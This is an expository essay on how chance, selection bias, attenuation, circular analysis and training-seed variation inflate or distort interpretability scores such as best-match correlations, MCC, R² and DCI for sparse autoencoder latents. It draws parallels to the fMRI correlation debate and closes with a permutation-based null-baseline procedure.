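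Whether shrinking the latent space raises or lowers the bound depends on whether the score is a correlation or a cosine. Suppose a network shrinks from 768 latents to ten. If the researcher correlates each latent with the labels over twenty examples, the number of candidates falls but the number of examples stays the same, so the bound drops from 0.72 to 0.475. If the researcher instead has a direction for the factor in the latent space and looks for the latent whose axis is closest to it, the number of candidates $m$ and the number of dimensions $D$ both fall from 768 to ten, and the bound rises from 0.13 to 0.63. It rises because $D$ shrinks by a factor of 77, while $\ln m$ shrinks only by a factor of three.

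So a small latent space makes a high best-match correlation more impressive and a high best-match cosine less impressive, other things being equal.

The same cutoff can therefore exclude chance matches in a large space but not in a small one. Researchers who compare SAEs often count two features as the same if the cosine between their directions is at least 0.7. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses this rule to decide whether a feature reappears when the same SAE is retrained from a different random start. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the share of features whose best match exceeds 0.7, along with the average best-match score, called the "mean max cosine". In 768 dimensions, random directions fall far short of the cutoff. Even with 131,072 of them to choose from, the bound is 0.17. In ten dimensions, with 1,000 random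 directions to choose from, more than 99.9% of features would have a match of at least 0.7 by chance.

But real SAE directions are not spread evenly over the space. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that, in SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, the cosines between directions and their nearest neighbours were substantially higher than random directions would give. When directions crowd into part of a space, the effective dimension is lower than the nominal one. In the extreme case where 1,000 candidates and the factor's direction all lie within the same ten dimensions of a 768-dimensional space, the bound is 0.89 rather than 0.13.

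### Latents that overlap and latents that rarely fire

The 22% chance for the best of ten depends on the ten latents being independent, and latents in a trained network usually aren't. If all ten were copies of one latent, the search would have only one real candidate, and the chance of reaching 0.50 would be the original 2.5%. If they formed five pairs of copies, the chance would be about 12%, and the 5% threshold would be 0.56 instead of 0.60.

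Dependence can also raise the probability, but only slightly. The probability that at least one latent passes cannot exceed the sum of the ten separate probabilities, which is 24.8%. So as long as the labels are Gaussian and unrelated to the latents, it lies between 2.5% and 24.8% for any ten latents. Zhang's bound needs no assumption about how the candidates relate to each other for the same reason. He pictures a cap around each candidate on the sphere. The factor's random direction scores above $x$ if it lands in one of the caps, and overlapping caps cover less of the sphere than separate ones.

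Partial overlap is harder to convert into a count. Gong and colleagues treat the case where every pair of latents has the same correlation $\rho$. Each latent is then a mixture of a part of its own and a part common to all. When there are many latents and $\rho$ is positive, the largest (signed) correlation is approximately

$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\times(\text{largest of } m \text{ independent ones})+\sqrt{\rho}\times(\text{one shared draw}).$$

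Searching through more latents increases only the first term. At $\rho=0.8$ that term's weight is 0.45, so the search gains less than half of what it would at $\rho=0$.

Moderate overlap within a large set has much less effect. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) simulated the chance maximum for 1,000 independent variables, and again after giving 500 of them correlations of 0.8 with one another. This changed the distribution only slightly, as expected when the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of variables. Even removing the 500 related variables entirely would have lowered the bound for 50 examples only from 0.50 to 0.48. The simulation was a mild test because the other 500 variables stayed independent, and a set in which all the variables overlap could behave quite differently.

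The Gaussian assumption can matter more than independence. Only one side of the comparison has to be Gaussian, so if the labels are Gaussian, the latents can have any distribution, including the mostly-zero values of an SAE. But labels for concepts are often yes or no, and then both sides can be far from Gaussian. Suppose one of 20 images contains a cat, and an unrelated latent fires on only one image, chosen at random. The latent has a 1 in 20 chance of firing on the cat image, which would give a correlation of 1. Otherwise the correlation is about −0.05. With ten such latents firing independently, the probability of at least one perfect correlation is 40%, whereas for Gaussian data it would be zero.

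### Combining latents

Researchers can also use a linear probe to search over every direction in the latent space, not just the single latents, which makes the chance score even higher.

For unrelated Gaussian labels the average is easy to derive. The centred labels, scaled to length 1, point in a random direction in $n-1$ dimensions. Choose perpendicular axes in that space so that the first $m$ cover everything that weighted sums of the latents can produce. The squared coordinates of the label direction add up to 1, and by symmetry each has an average of $1/(n-1)$. The probe's $R^2$, on the examples used to fit it, is the sum of the first $m$ squared coordinates. So under chance

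$$\text{average }R^2=\frac{m}{n-1}.$$

With ten latents and twenty examples, this is 10/19, or 0.53. A probe fitted to ten latents of pure noise explains, on average, about half the variance in brightness, twice the quarter that latent 7 explained. In one case out of twenty, it would explain 78% or more. Relationships among the latents don't change these figures, provided that none is an exact weighted sum of the others. With nineteen such latents, the fit is perfect whatever the labels are. Joshi and colleagues described a language model with far fewer labelled samples than internal dimensions, which is well past that point.

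A search for three or four SAE latents that jointly track a concept covers many subsets of latents, and also the weights within each subset. Fan and colleagues derive how high the correlation can get by chance when a researcher picks the best $s$ of $m$ variables and the best weights for them. If the variables are uncorrelated and $n$ is large enough relative to $s$ and $\ln m$, then $n$ times the squared correlation behaves like the sum of the $s$ largest of $m$ squared standard normal numbers, so each variable added to the subset adds the next-largest square.

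Their example comes from genetics. They took the activity of one gene in 90 people and tried to predict it from 47,292 other measurements of gene activity. A standard method for selecting variables, the LASSO, picked 25 of these, and a fit on the 25 had a correlation of 0.92 with the observed activity. There are more than $10^{91}$ ways to choose 25 measurements out of 47,292, and Fan and colleagues concluded that the 0.92 was no better than chance. They also forced the method to select fewer measurements, and compared each fit with what the best subset of the same size would achieve if the response were unrelated to all of them:

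| Measurements selected | Correlation of the fit | Chance median | Level that chance exceeds 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 14 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 21 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The fit's correlation rises with every row, but the chance level rises faster. Only the fits with two or three measurements exceed the 10% level, and the fit with three barely does.

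The other measurements may still be related to the gene. The comparison is with the best of all possible subsets, and the LASSO doesn't search through all of them, so a fit built on real relations can fall below the chance level. Fan and colleagues point this out and simulated cases in which four variables out of 400 truly affected the response. With 100 examples and heavily overlapping variables, about 70% of the fits were no better than the chance level. That share fell to 2.5% with 160 examples and much less overlap.

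## How noise changes a true correlation and a selected one

Suppose latent 7 really does follow brightness. The correlation the researcher observes will still differ from the true one, and the error can have three sources.

| Source of noise | What a repeat would change | Do more images help? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | twenty different images | yes |
| Measurement | new labels or latent values for the same images | not with the shrinkage it causes |
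| Training | the network, retrained from another random start | no |

Sampling noise can push a correlation up or down. If the researcher had chosen latent 7 in advance, the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.50 with twenty images would run from 0.07 to 0.77. Measurement noise mostly pulls correlations towards zero. Labels can be noisy because a person who rates the same image twice may give two different ratings. Latents can be noisy too, as in a variational autoencoder, which draws each latent's value at random around a mean that it computes from the image.

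### Attenuation

The *reliability* of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from the true value and not from error. Researchers can estimate it by measuring the same things twice and correlating the two sets of results. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, give the standard formula for its effect:

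$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}_x\times\text{reliability}_y}.$$

This shrinkage is called *attenuation*. A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of the two variables' standard deviations. Random errors in the latent and in the labels are independent, so on average they don't change the covariance. But they increase both standard deviations, so the correlation shrinks.

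If the true correlation is 0.70 and both reliabilities are 0.6, the researcher should expect to see $0.70\times0.6=0.42$, which is also the median for the best of ten unrelated latents with twenty examples. Noisier labels weaken a real correlation but don't lower the chance maximum, because a latent unrelated to brightness is also unrelated to brightness plus labelling errors. With perfect measurements, latent 7 would have a stronger correlation than all nine independent, unrelated latents in about 95% of samples of twenty images. With reliabilities of 0.6, this would happen in only about half of samples.

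More images would make latent 7's correlation more likely to exceed the chance maximum. With 100 images, the median chance maximum drops to 0.18, while the expected correlation for latent 7 stays at 0.42. Averaging four independent ratings of each image would also help, because it raises the reliability of the labels from 0.6 to 0.86 and so raises the expected correlation to 0.50.

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula is a reasonable way to undo attenuation for a latent chosen in advance, if the reliabilities are well estimated. For a latent selected by a search, it can be badly misleading, because it raises a correlation of 0.42 that is pure noise to 0.70. The formula also assumes that the two sets of errors are unrelated. If another neural network produced the labels, and it makes errors on the same images as the network under study, the shared errors can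 raise the correlation.

### Selection bias

Attenuation makes true correlations look too small. Picking the largest one makes it look too big.

If two latents each have a true correlation of 0.30 with brightness, and noise independently adds or subtracts 0.20 with equal probability, each measured correlation is 0.10 or 0.50 and averages the true value. But the larger of the two is 0.50 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.40. With ten such latents, the largest is 0.50 in all but one case in 1,024. This overestimate is called *selection bias*. It arises because the researcher chose which correlation to report by its size, even though each latent's estimate is right on average.

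The result is similar with realistic noise. If ten latents all have a true correlation of 0.30 and the researcher has twenty images, the largest measured correlation will be about 0.60 on average. If the researcher then measures that same latent on twenty new images, its correlation will be about 0.30 on average.

Selection bias differs from the false positives in the previous section because all ten latents here are truly related to brightness. Correcting for the number of latents can establish that a relation exists, but it leaves the correlation inflated.

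### The dispute over brain–behaviour correlations

The best-known debate about selection bias in correlations took place in neuroscience. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and measures a blood-flow signal in each. Researchers look for voxels whose activity correlates with, say, people's anxiety scores. This is the same search as the one for latent 7, but with far more candidates and often fewer examples.

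Vul and colleagues noticed that many published correlations looked too high to be possible. They judged that personality scales rarely have reliabilities above 0.8, and voxel measurements rarely above 0.7. Even a perfect underlying relation should then appear as about $\sqrt{0.8\times0.7}$, which they give as 0.74. Published values went as high as 0.96. (The limit applies to averages. With twelve people, sampling noise alone would push a perfect relation past 0.80 about a third of the time.)

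Vul and colleagues collected 55 papers with 274 significant correlations and asked the researchers how they had calculated the correlations. Of the 53 teams that answered, 28 had correlated every voxel with the behavioural measure, kept the voxels that correlated strongly, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. To show the effect of this selection, Vul and colleagues simulated experiments with ten people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. The selected voxels correlated strongly with the made-up behavioural score, and the scatter plot looked convincing. They also searched ten days of data on 3,315 New York stocks and found a set whose prices had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island.

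The journal published several replies alongside the paper. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, argued that searching the whole brain is a valid one-step way to find regions with reliable correlations, and that the correlation reported afterwards only describes the result of that test. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, called the argument overstated and its valid points familiar. Lazar (2009), in *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, wrote that the problem is a type of selection bias, so it is neither new nor unique to fMRI.

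Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but attributed most of the inflation to small samples. In his main example, a team measures ten brain regions, chosen in advance, in twenty people, which happen to be the same dimensions as the search for latent 7. The true correlation is 0.40 in every region, and the team uses a threshold of $p<0.005$ to allow for the ten tests. A correlation then has to reach about 0.60 to be significant. Only 13% do, and those average 0.69. Anyone who reads only the significant results therefore gets a figure far above 0.40, even though nobody selected voxels.

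In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) accept that small samples matter but think they act together with selection. If the team reported all ten regions, the average would be unbiased, but searching thousands of voxels and reporting only the strongest correlations leaves out the rest by design. This seems right, and it makes the disagreement smaller than it sounds, because in both accounts selection causes the bias and sample size determines how large it is.

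No commentator denied the inflation, but they disputed whether readers had ever taken the correlations as estimates of strength. As evidence that some did, Vul and colleagues cite a paper which reported that one brain region explained 74% of the variance in a behavioural measure, compared with 16% for a questionnaire, and predicted better personality research as a result. They also say that nobody can calculate the inflation without reanalysing the data. They knew of one such reanalysis, by Poldrack and Mumford, in which a correlation fell from about 0.81 to about 0.56, reducing the variance explained from 66% to 31%.

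Later studies with many more people have mostly found weak correlations. *Using Simulations to Explore Sampling Distributions* cites one that compared resting brain activity with personality traits in 884 people, where the largest correlation was 0.27. Resting activity may be less informative than activity during a well-chosen task, so this does not settle what the earlier studies should have found. The sample size a study needs also depends on the method. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) argue for samples of thousands in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) reply in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that models combining many brain regions can work with fewer people.

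### Circular analysis

An analysis is *circular* if the researcher selects what to analyse using the same data they then analyse, and the selection favours the result. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) looked for circular analyses in all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one in 57 papers (42%) and could not tell for another 20. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion may often have been small or irrelevant to those claims.

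One of their demonstrations shows a mistake that interpretability researchers could easily make. People in a scanner looked at pictures of objects while doing one of two judgment tasks. The team used all the data to choose voxels that responded differently to any two conditions. They split the data only after that, training a classifier on one half and testing it on the other. The classifier identified both the task and the type of object with over 90% accuracy, and it did equally well when the team replaced the recordings with random numbers.

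The team split the data after choosing the voxels, so the test half had already influenced the choice. When they kept the test half out of the selection, accuracy on random numbers fell to the 50% expected by chance. On the real recordings, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% and stayed significant. So the original finding about the task was an artefact, and the one about object type was real but exaggerated. A researcher makes the same mistake by picking the SAE latents that correlate best with a concept on all the examples and then cross-validating a probe on those latents.

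Their other demonstration starts from a correct discovery. They simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, correcting properly for the number of voxels, and then compared A with B within it. The true difference was zero, but the test was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations. Voxels in which noise had happened to raise the response to A were more likely to be included, which biased the comparison toward A.

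Five participants in the debate, including Kriegeskorte, Lindquist, Nichols and Vul, later wrote a joint statement, *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. They agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, and that slight distortions are common in the literature while severe errors are less common. They still disagreed about whether papers should print circular estimates, even with a warning.

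### Gaps between latents and averages over a few

Some scores reward a factor for having one clear winner among the latents. The *mutual information gap* (MIG) starts from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor, it subtracts the second-best latent's value from the best latent's value and divides by the factor's entropy, its total uncertainty. *Separated attribute predictability* (SAP) does something similar with prediction accuracy. For a numerical factor, it is the difference between the two largest squared correlations:

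$$\text{SAP}_j=r^2_{\text{best},j}-r^2_{\text{second},j}.$$

These gaps are much less stable than the correlations they are computed from. If the two leading latents have true correlations of 0.70 and 0.65 with brightness, the true gap between their squares is $0.49-0.42$, or about 0.07. With twenty images, the standard error of that gap is about 0.2, three times its true size (assuming the latents are related only through brightness). The weaker latent has the higher measured correlation in more than a third of samples. Because the score always subtracts the smaller value from the larger, errors in opposite directions can't cancel, and the measured gap averages roughly 0.18.

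A best-match score barely drops when two good latents swap ranks, since either gives about 0.7. A gap-based score depends as much on the second latent as on the first. If a network represents brightness equally well in two latents, its true gap is zero. That may be the intended result if the aim is one latent per factor, but the gap doesn't measure how well either latent tracks brightness.

An average over a few latents or factors can also be imprecise. Suppose five factors have best-match scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Their average is 0.60, with a standard error of 0.13, and a 95% interval based on five values runs from about 0.24 to 0.96. That interval is relevant if the five factors represent the many others that the researcher might have labelled. If they are the only factors of interest, the choice of factors adds no uncertainty, but each score is still noisy.

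An average interpretability score varies less when it covers more latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeatedly averaged an automated interpretability score over a new random set of an SAE's latents. The average varied by about 0.010 between repeats with 200 latents and by about 0.003 with 1,000. These errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of latents, so with only ten latents the average would vary by something like 0.03 to 0.045.

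### Tokens and steps that are not independent

All the chance levels so far assume independent examples. Language-model studies often use thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a few documents, and neighbouring tokens tend to have similar latent values. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent examples that would carry as much information as the tokens do.

For documents of $c$ tokens each, let $\rho_x$ be the correlation between a latent's values on two tokens of the same document, and $\rho_y$ the same for the labels. If the latent and the factor are unrelated, the chance correlation between them varies as much as it would with

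$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(c-1)\,\rho_x\rho_y}$$

independent examples. Take twenty documents of fifty tokens, labelled for sentiment. Every token in a document has the same label, so $\rho_y=1$. If $\rho_x=0.5$, the 1,000 tokens are worth only $1000/25.5$, or about 39 examples. The product in the formula matters, though. If the labels vary from token to token with no pattern within a document, $\rho_y$ is zero and the 1,000 tokens count in full, however sluggish the latent is.

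Successive steps of a trajectory, such as an agent's path through a maze, behave similarly. If the similarity between steps fades steadily with distance, and neighbouring steps have correlations of $a$ for the latent and $b$ for the factor, then for a long trajectory

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}.$$

With $a=b=0.9$, 200 steps carry about as much information as 21 independent ones. A researcher who treats all 200 as independent would expect the best of ten unrelated latents to reach a correlation of about 0.13. It would actually reach about 0.41, so an ordinary chance result would look like overwhelming evidence.

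Treating dependent observations as independent is called *pseudoreplication*. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, checked one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found it in 12% of the papers. He suspected it in another 36%, which did not give enough detail to confirm it.

### Variation between training runs

Even with unlimited data and perfect labels, the researcher would learn about only one trained network. Networks start from random numbers and see their training data in random order, so training again with a different *seed* (the number that sets this randomness) gives a different network. In a 2019 study that led to *A Sober Look*, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods, six settings per method, fifty seeds and seven datasets. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement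 scores, and method and setting together explained 59%. The remaining two fifths or so was due to chance, so a poor setting with a lucky seed could score higher than a good setting with an unlucky one.

Those were small image models. For SAEs trained on language models, Chanin separated noise in the scoring procedure from differences between training runs. To measure the scoring noise, he ran each test in a standard benchmark suite five times, with different seeds, on one trained SAE with about 65,000 latents. Because the SAE didn't change, any spread in the scores came from the tests.

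| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Targeted deletion of 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column gives how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, with one run of the test each, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. This threshold is 3.93 times the standard deviation, a large multiple because both scores are noisy and the standard deviation is estimated from only five runs. The threshold is small for every test in the table except targeted deletion, where it is nearly as large as the score. Targeted deletion checks whether removing the latents tied to one concept damages a probe for that concept more than it damages probes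 for other concepts.

A comparison between training methods can be unreliable even when the test has little noise. Chanin also trained four slightly different versions of one SAE design, with three seeds each, and scored them repeatedly during training. For probing with one latent on five datasets, differences between versions made up 5% of the variance, differences between seeds made up 71%, and changes during training made up the rest. Only seven of 34 metrics showed a clear difference between versions, by a standard that pure noise would meet less than once in a thousand tries. Four of those seven measure how well the SAE rebuilds the model's activations, and the other three concern concepts.

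For nine of the 34 metrics, a different version ranked first with each of the three seeds. With four versions, random rankings would produce this result 38% of the time, so Chanin treats it only as an illustration. Three seeds also give imprecise estimates of the shares. The tests did better on very different SAEs, where the average correlation between two metrics' rankings was 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the four similar versions.

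A second network is needed only if the claim is that this training method produces a brightness latent, rather than that latent 7 of this network represents brightness. A retrained network may have nothing that corresponds to latent 7. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of SAE features recur when the seed changes. Reporting the best of several runs would reintroduce selection bias, since the best of five equally good runs scores on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the method's average.

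## What standard scores give for a representation made of noise

The chance levels so far come from calculations about correlations. Joshi and colleagues instead tested whole scores by applying them to representations whose quality they already knew, including one made of pure noise. They drew the factors at random and computed the latents from them with a fixed formula, without training any networks, so poor training could not explain a wrong score. They mostly used five factors and 1,000 examples, except when they varied these sizes, and averaged over five random seeds.

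### Four requirements

In the simplest of these artificial representations, each latent is a rescaled copy of one factor, and every score should be perfect. In others, each latent mixes several factors, some factors are missing, or several latents share the information about one factor. Joshi and colleagues set four requirements for a score and summarise how the common ones do:

| Requirement | MCC | DCI disentanglement | Probe $R^2$ |
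|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations among the factors don't affect the score | fails | partly meets it | meets it |
| The score drops if a factor is missing, unless the remaining factors determine it | fails | partly meets it | partly meets it |
| Extra latents that recover the factors no better don't affect the score | fails | fails | fails |
| Noise scores about 0 | fails | partly meets it | meets it |

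The exception for missing factors exists because some factors determine others. In an electrical circuit, voltage is current times resistance, so a representation that contains the current and the resistance loses no information by leaving out the voltage. When the missing factor was the cube of another factor, $R^2$ and DCI stayed near 1, as they should. No score was correct when the missing factor depended jointly on two others.

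The MCC stayed at 1.0 even when nine of ten independent factors were missing from the representation, because Joshi and colleagues average it over the matched pairs only. Dividing the summed correlations by the number of factors would have given 0.1, close to the $R^2$ score.

Extra latents can raise or lower a score. When two latents held the sine and cosine of each factor, the MCC was about 0.85. With ten latents per factor, it fell to about 0.65, although the latents together still determined every factor. DCI rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80 as the number of latents went from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, even though every latent mixed the factors.

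More data would not fix any of these problems. It does fix the scores for noise, which are high only when examples are scarce.

### The MCC of noise

Joshi and colleagues tested noise by drawing every latent uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the factors. Gaussian noise gave nearly the same scores. The table shows the MCCs they report when there are as many latents as factors, next to their approximation for the chance maximum, $\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$. The last column shows the exact average best-match score for ten noise latents and a Gaussian factor, with 100, 50, 20 and 10 examples.

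| $m/n$ | Reported MCC of noise | $\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$ | Average best match, ten latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The reported scores look too high. The approximation depends on $m$ and $n$ separately, and its stated values imply ten latents. The MCC can't exceed the average of the factors' best-match scores, because requiring a different latent for each factor can't raise that average. With ten latents and twenty examples, the average is about 0.42, about half the reported 0.83.

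Other sizes with the same ratio of latents to examples don't explain the 0.83 either. With one latent and two examples, every correlation is −1 or 1. Two latents and four examples would give an average best match of 0.67, and larger sizes give lower averages. The settings that Joshi and colleagues list start at 50 examples, where the average best match of 25 latents would be only about 0.32.

They do not state how many latents and examples produced the reported scores. They say the scores differ from the approximation partly because it is loose for few latents, and partly because Student's $t$ distribution has heavy tails. Neither explanation seems right, because with ten latents the approximation is too high rather than too low, and the heavy tails disappear when $t$ is converted back into a correlation, which can't exceed 1.

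Perhaps they computed the MCC on only a fifth of the examples, since they set aside a fifth to test the probes behind $R^2$ and DCI, but this doesn't fit every row. Twenty examples would become four, and with four examples the best of ten unrelated latents averages 0.91, which one-to-one pairing would lower to about 0.83. Ten examples would become two, and the MCC would then be exactly 1 instead of 0.95.

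So noise can get a substantial MCC from a small sample, but the reported figures are not safe to use as chance levels.

### The rule of one latent per ten examples

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the MCC is unreliable once $m/n$, the ratio of latents to examples, reaches 0.1. Their approximation doesn't support this rule, because it depends on $(\ln m)/n$ instead of $m/n$. With 4,096 latents and 40,960 examples, the ratio is 0.1, but the approximation gives an MCC of only 0.02 for noise.

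A theorem by Cai and Jiang leads to the same conclusion. It concerns the largest correlation between any two of $p$ independent Gaussian variables, measured on $n$ examples. As $n$ grows, this correlation tends to zero whenever $\ln p/n$ does, even if there are always ten times as many variables as examples. If $\ln p/n$ tends to a constant $\beta$, the largest correlation tends to $\sqrt{1-e^{-4\beta}}$. It tends to 1 only if $\ln p$ grows faster than $n$. The MCC of noise is an average of correlations from such a set, so it also tends to zero whenever $\ln p/n$ does.

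The next table uses the approximation to compare the rule with what different numbers of latents need.

| Latents | Examples at $m/n=0.1$ | Chance maximum with that many examples | Examples that lower the chance maximum to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.21 | 460 |
| 4,096 | 40,960 | 0.02 | 1,660 |
| 131,072 | 1,310,720 | 0.004 | 2,360 |

If a researcher wants the highest score that arises by chance to be at most 0.1, the rule is too lenient for ten latents and far too strict for a large SAE.

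The approximation column suggests that Joshi and colleagues kept $m$ at ten in the simulations. If so, they changed $m/n$ only by changing $n$, and the ratio could have seemed to matter even if the score depended only on $n$. The simulations could not distinguish between the two.

Their warning about language models is still partly right. With 4,096 latents and 300 labelled examples, Zhang's bound on the chance maximum is 0.23, so a best-match score of 0.3 would be weak evidence of a relation. A score of 0.9 would be far above what noise produces.

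In any formula, $m$ has to be the total number of latents searched. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated images and sequences for methods that try to recover causal factors, includes an "over-complete MCC" for networks with more latents than factors. It selects as many latents as there are factors, choosing those that match the factors best, and then computes the ordinary MCC on them. With five factors, 512 latents and twenty examples, the bound is 0.71, but counting only the five selected latents would give 0.40.

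### Why $R^2$ stays near zero

Of the three common scores, only $R^2$ stayed near 0 for noise at every combination of sizes, because Joshi and colleagues fitted each probe to 80% of the examples and computed $R^2$ on the other 20%.

$R^2$ is no safer than the MCC when it is computed on the examples used for the fit. For noise it averages $m/(n-1)$, or 0.53 for ten latents and twenty images, so here the ratio of latents to examples does matter. The fitted weights reflect accidental patterns in those twenty images. New images don't have the same patterns, so the predictions for them are unrelated to their labels.

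The predictions still vary from image to image, which makes them worse than guessing the average brightness every time. If the latents and labels are Gaussian and unrelated, and the probe is an ordinary least-squares fit to $n$ examples, then on new examples

$$\text{expected }R^2=1-\left(1+\frac1n\right)\frac{n-2}{n-m-2}.$$

A least-squares linear probe fitted to ten latents of Gaussian noise has an expected held-out R² of about −1.36 with twenty training examples and about −0.01 with 1,000. Probes that shrink their weights towards zero score closer to 0 in small samples.

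Held-out $R^2$ can be unreliable with few examples, even when a latent does encode a factor. In one test where each latent was a nonlinear function of a single factor, $R^2$ with 50 examples had a standard deviation of about 0.35 between runs, compared with less than 0.01 for the MCC. Joshi and colleagues recommend at least 500 examples for $R^2$ in such cases. With the twenty labelled images, a researcher who switched from the best match to a held-out probe would be much less likely to mistake noise for a brightness latent, but could easily miss a real one.

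### DCI and other scores for noise

DCI disentanglement for noise was near 0 with many examples and moderately inflated with few, especially when there were not many more latents than factors. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the LASSO probe, which sets most weights to exactly zero but keeps a few noise latents by chance.

Suppose a noise latent by chance gets a nonzero weight in the probe for brightness and in no other probe. All its importance goes to one factor, so its disentanglement is a perfect 1, however badly the probe predicts brightness. Latents with no weight in any probe don't count towards the average, so a few chance weights can determine the overall score. The researcher could detect the poor predictions by computing the informativeness part of DCI on new examples.

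Using rank correlations in the MCC doesn't help, because they vary by chance about as much as ordinary correlations do. Joshi and colleagues also tried a version based on a measure of nonlinear dependence, which gave noise the highest scores of all. In their simulations, these scores stayed inflated as the number of examples grew.

### Correlated factors

The MCC can also be too generous when there is plenty of data, if the factors are correlated and the latents mix them. Two factors are enough to show this. Let brightness $B$ and contrast $C$ each have variance 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, and let the network's two latents be

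$$B+\varepsilon C\quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon B+C,$$

with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The covariance of $B$ with $B+\varepsilon C$ is $1+\varepsilon\rho$, and the variance of $B+\varepsilon C$ is $1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho$. The correlation is therefore

$$\frac{1+\varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho}}.$$

By symmetry, $C$ has the same correlation with the other latent. Joshi and colleagues show that swapping the pairs never gives a higher total, so this expression is also the MCC.

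When $\varepsilon=0.9$, both latents are almost even mixtures. If brightness and contrast are uncorrelated, the MCC is $1/\sqrt{1.81}$, or 0.74. If their correlation $\rho$ is 0.5, the MCC is 0.88. If it is 0.9, the MCC is $1.81/\sqrt{3.43}$, or 0.98, close to the 1 that unmixed latents would get. The network computes the same mixtures in all three cases. As $\rho$ falls below zero, the MCC drops to 0.44 at $\rho=-0.9$, then rises to 1 as $\rho$ approaches −1.

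In the simulations, mixed representations reached an MCC of 0.97, which is too high. DCI was too low. It fell to nearly 0 for almost any mixing, so it barely distinguished a mixed representation from one with no information. $R^2$ was unaffected by the correlations, but it can't show whether the latents are mixed.

The MCC of 0.98 is correct here, because a mixture of brightness and contrast follows brightness closely when the two have a correlation of 0.9. But it doesn't show that the latent represents brightness rather than contrast. On new images in which the two vary independently, the same latent would have a correlation of only 0.74 with brightness.

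Joshi and colleagues credit *The third pillar of causal analysis?* (2025) with the earlier observation that related factors can produce misleadingly high scores. That paper proposes an alternative, T-MEX, based on tests of conditional independence. Such a test can check, for example, whether a latent still varies with contrast among images of equal brightness, as it would if it mixed the two. When Joshi and colleagues tried T-MEX on unmixed latents, it stayed near 1 however strongly the factors were correlated, but with small samples it returned no value.

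## Null baselines: how to find what chance would score

The formulas for the chance maximum assume Gaussian labels, independent examples and one fixed score, and few real studies meet these assumptions. A researcher can instead measure what chance produces with a *null baseline*, which is the score that the same procedure gives on data, or on a network, in which the claimed relation no longer exists.

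### The procedure

To test whether any of the ten latents is related to brightness:

1. Run the full search on the real data and record the largest score.
2. Remove the claimed relation and change nothing else. Here that means shuffling the brightness labels among the images.
3. Rerun the whole search, with every latent, every factor and every definition of the score that the researcher tried.
4. Keep the largest score.
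5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 $B$ times.
6. Compute

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of null scores at least as large as the real one}}{B+1}.$$

The added 1 stands for the real result. If brightness has nothing to do with the latents, the real labelling is one more shuffle. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places in the ranking, so it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that this guarantee holds for any $B$, but that the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.0099 for 100.

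Suppose the researcher uses 999 shuffles. If the latents are independent, about 222 of the shuffles will produce a best correlation of at least 0.50, so $p \approx 223/1000$, or 0.22, which agrees with the earlier calculation. With only 20 shuffles the test would still be valid, but the p-value would typically be off by about 0.09.

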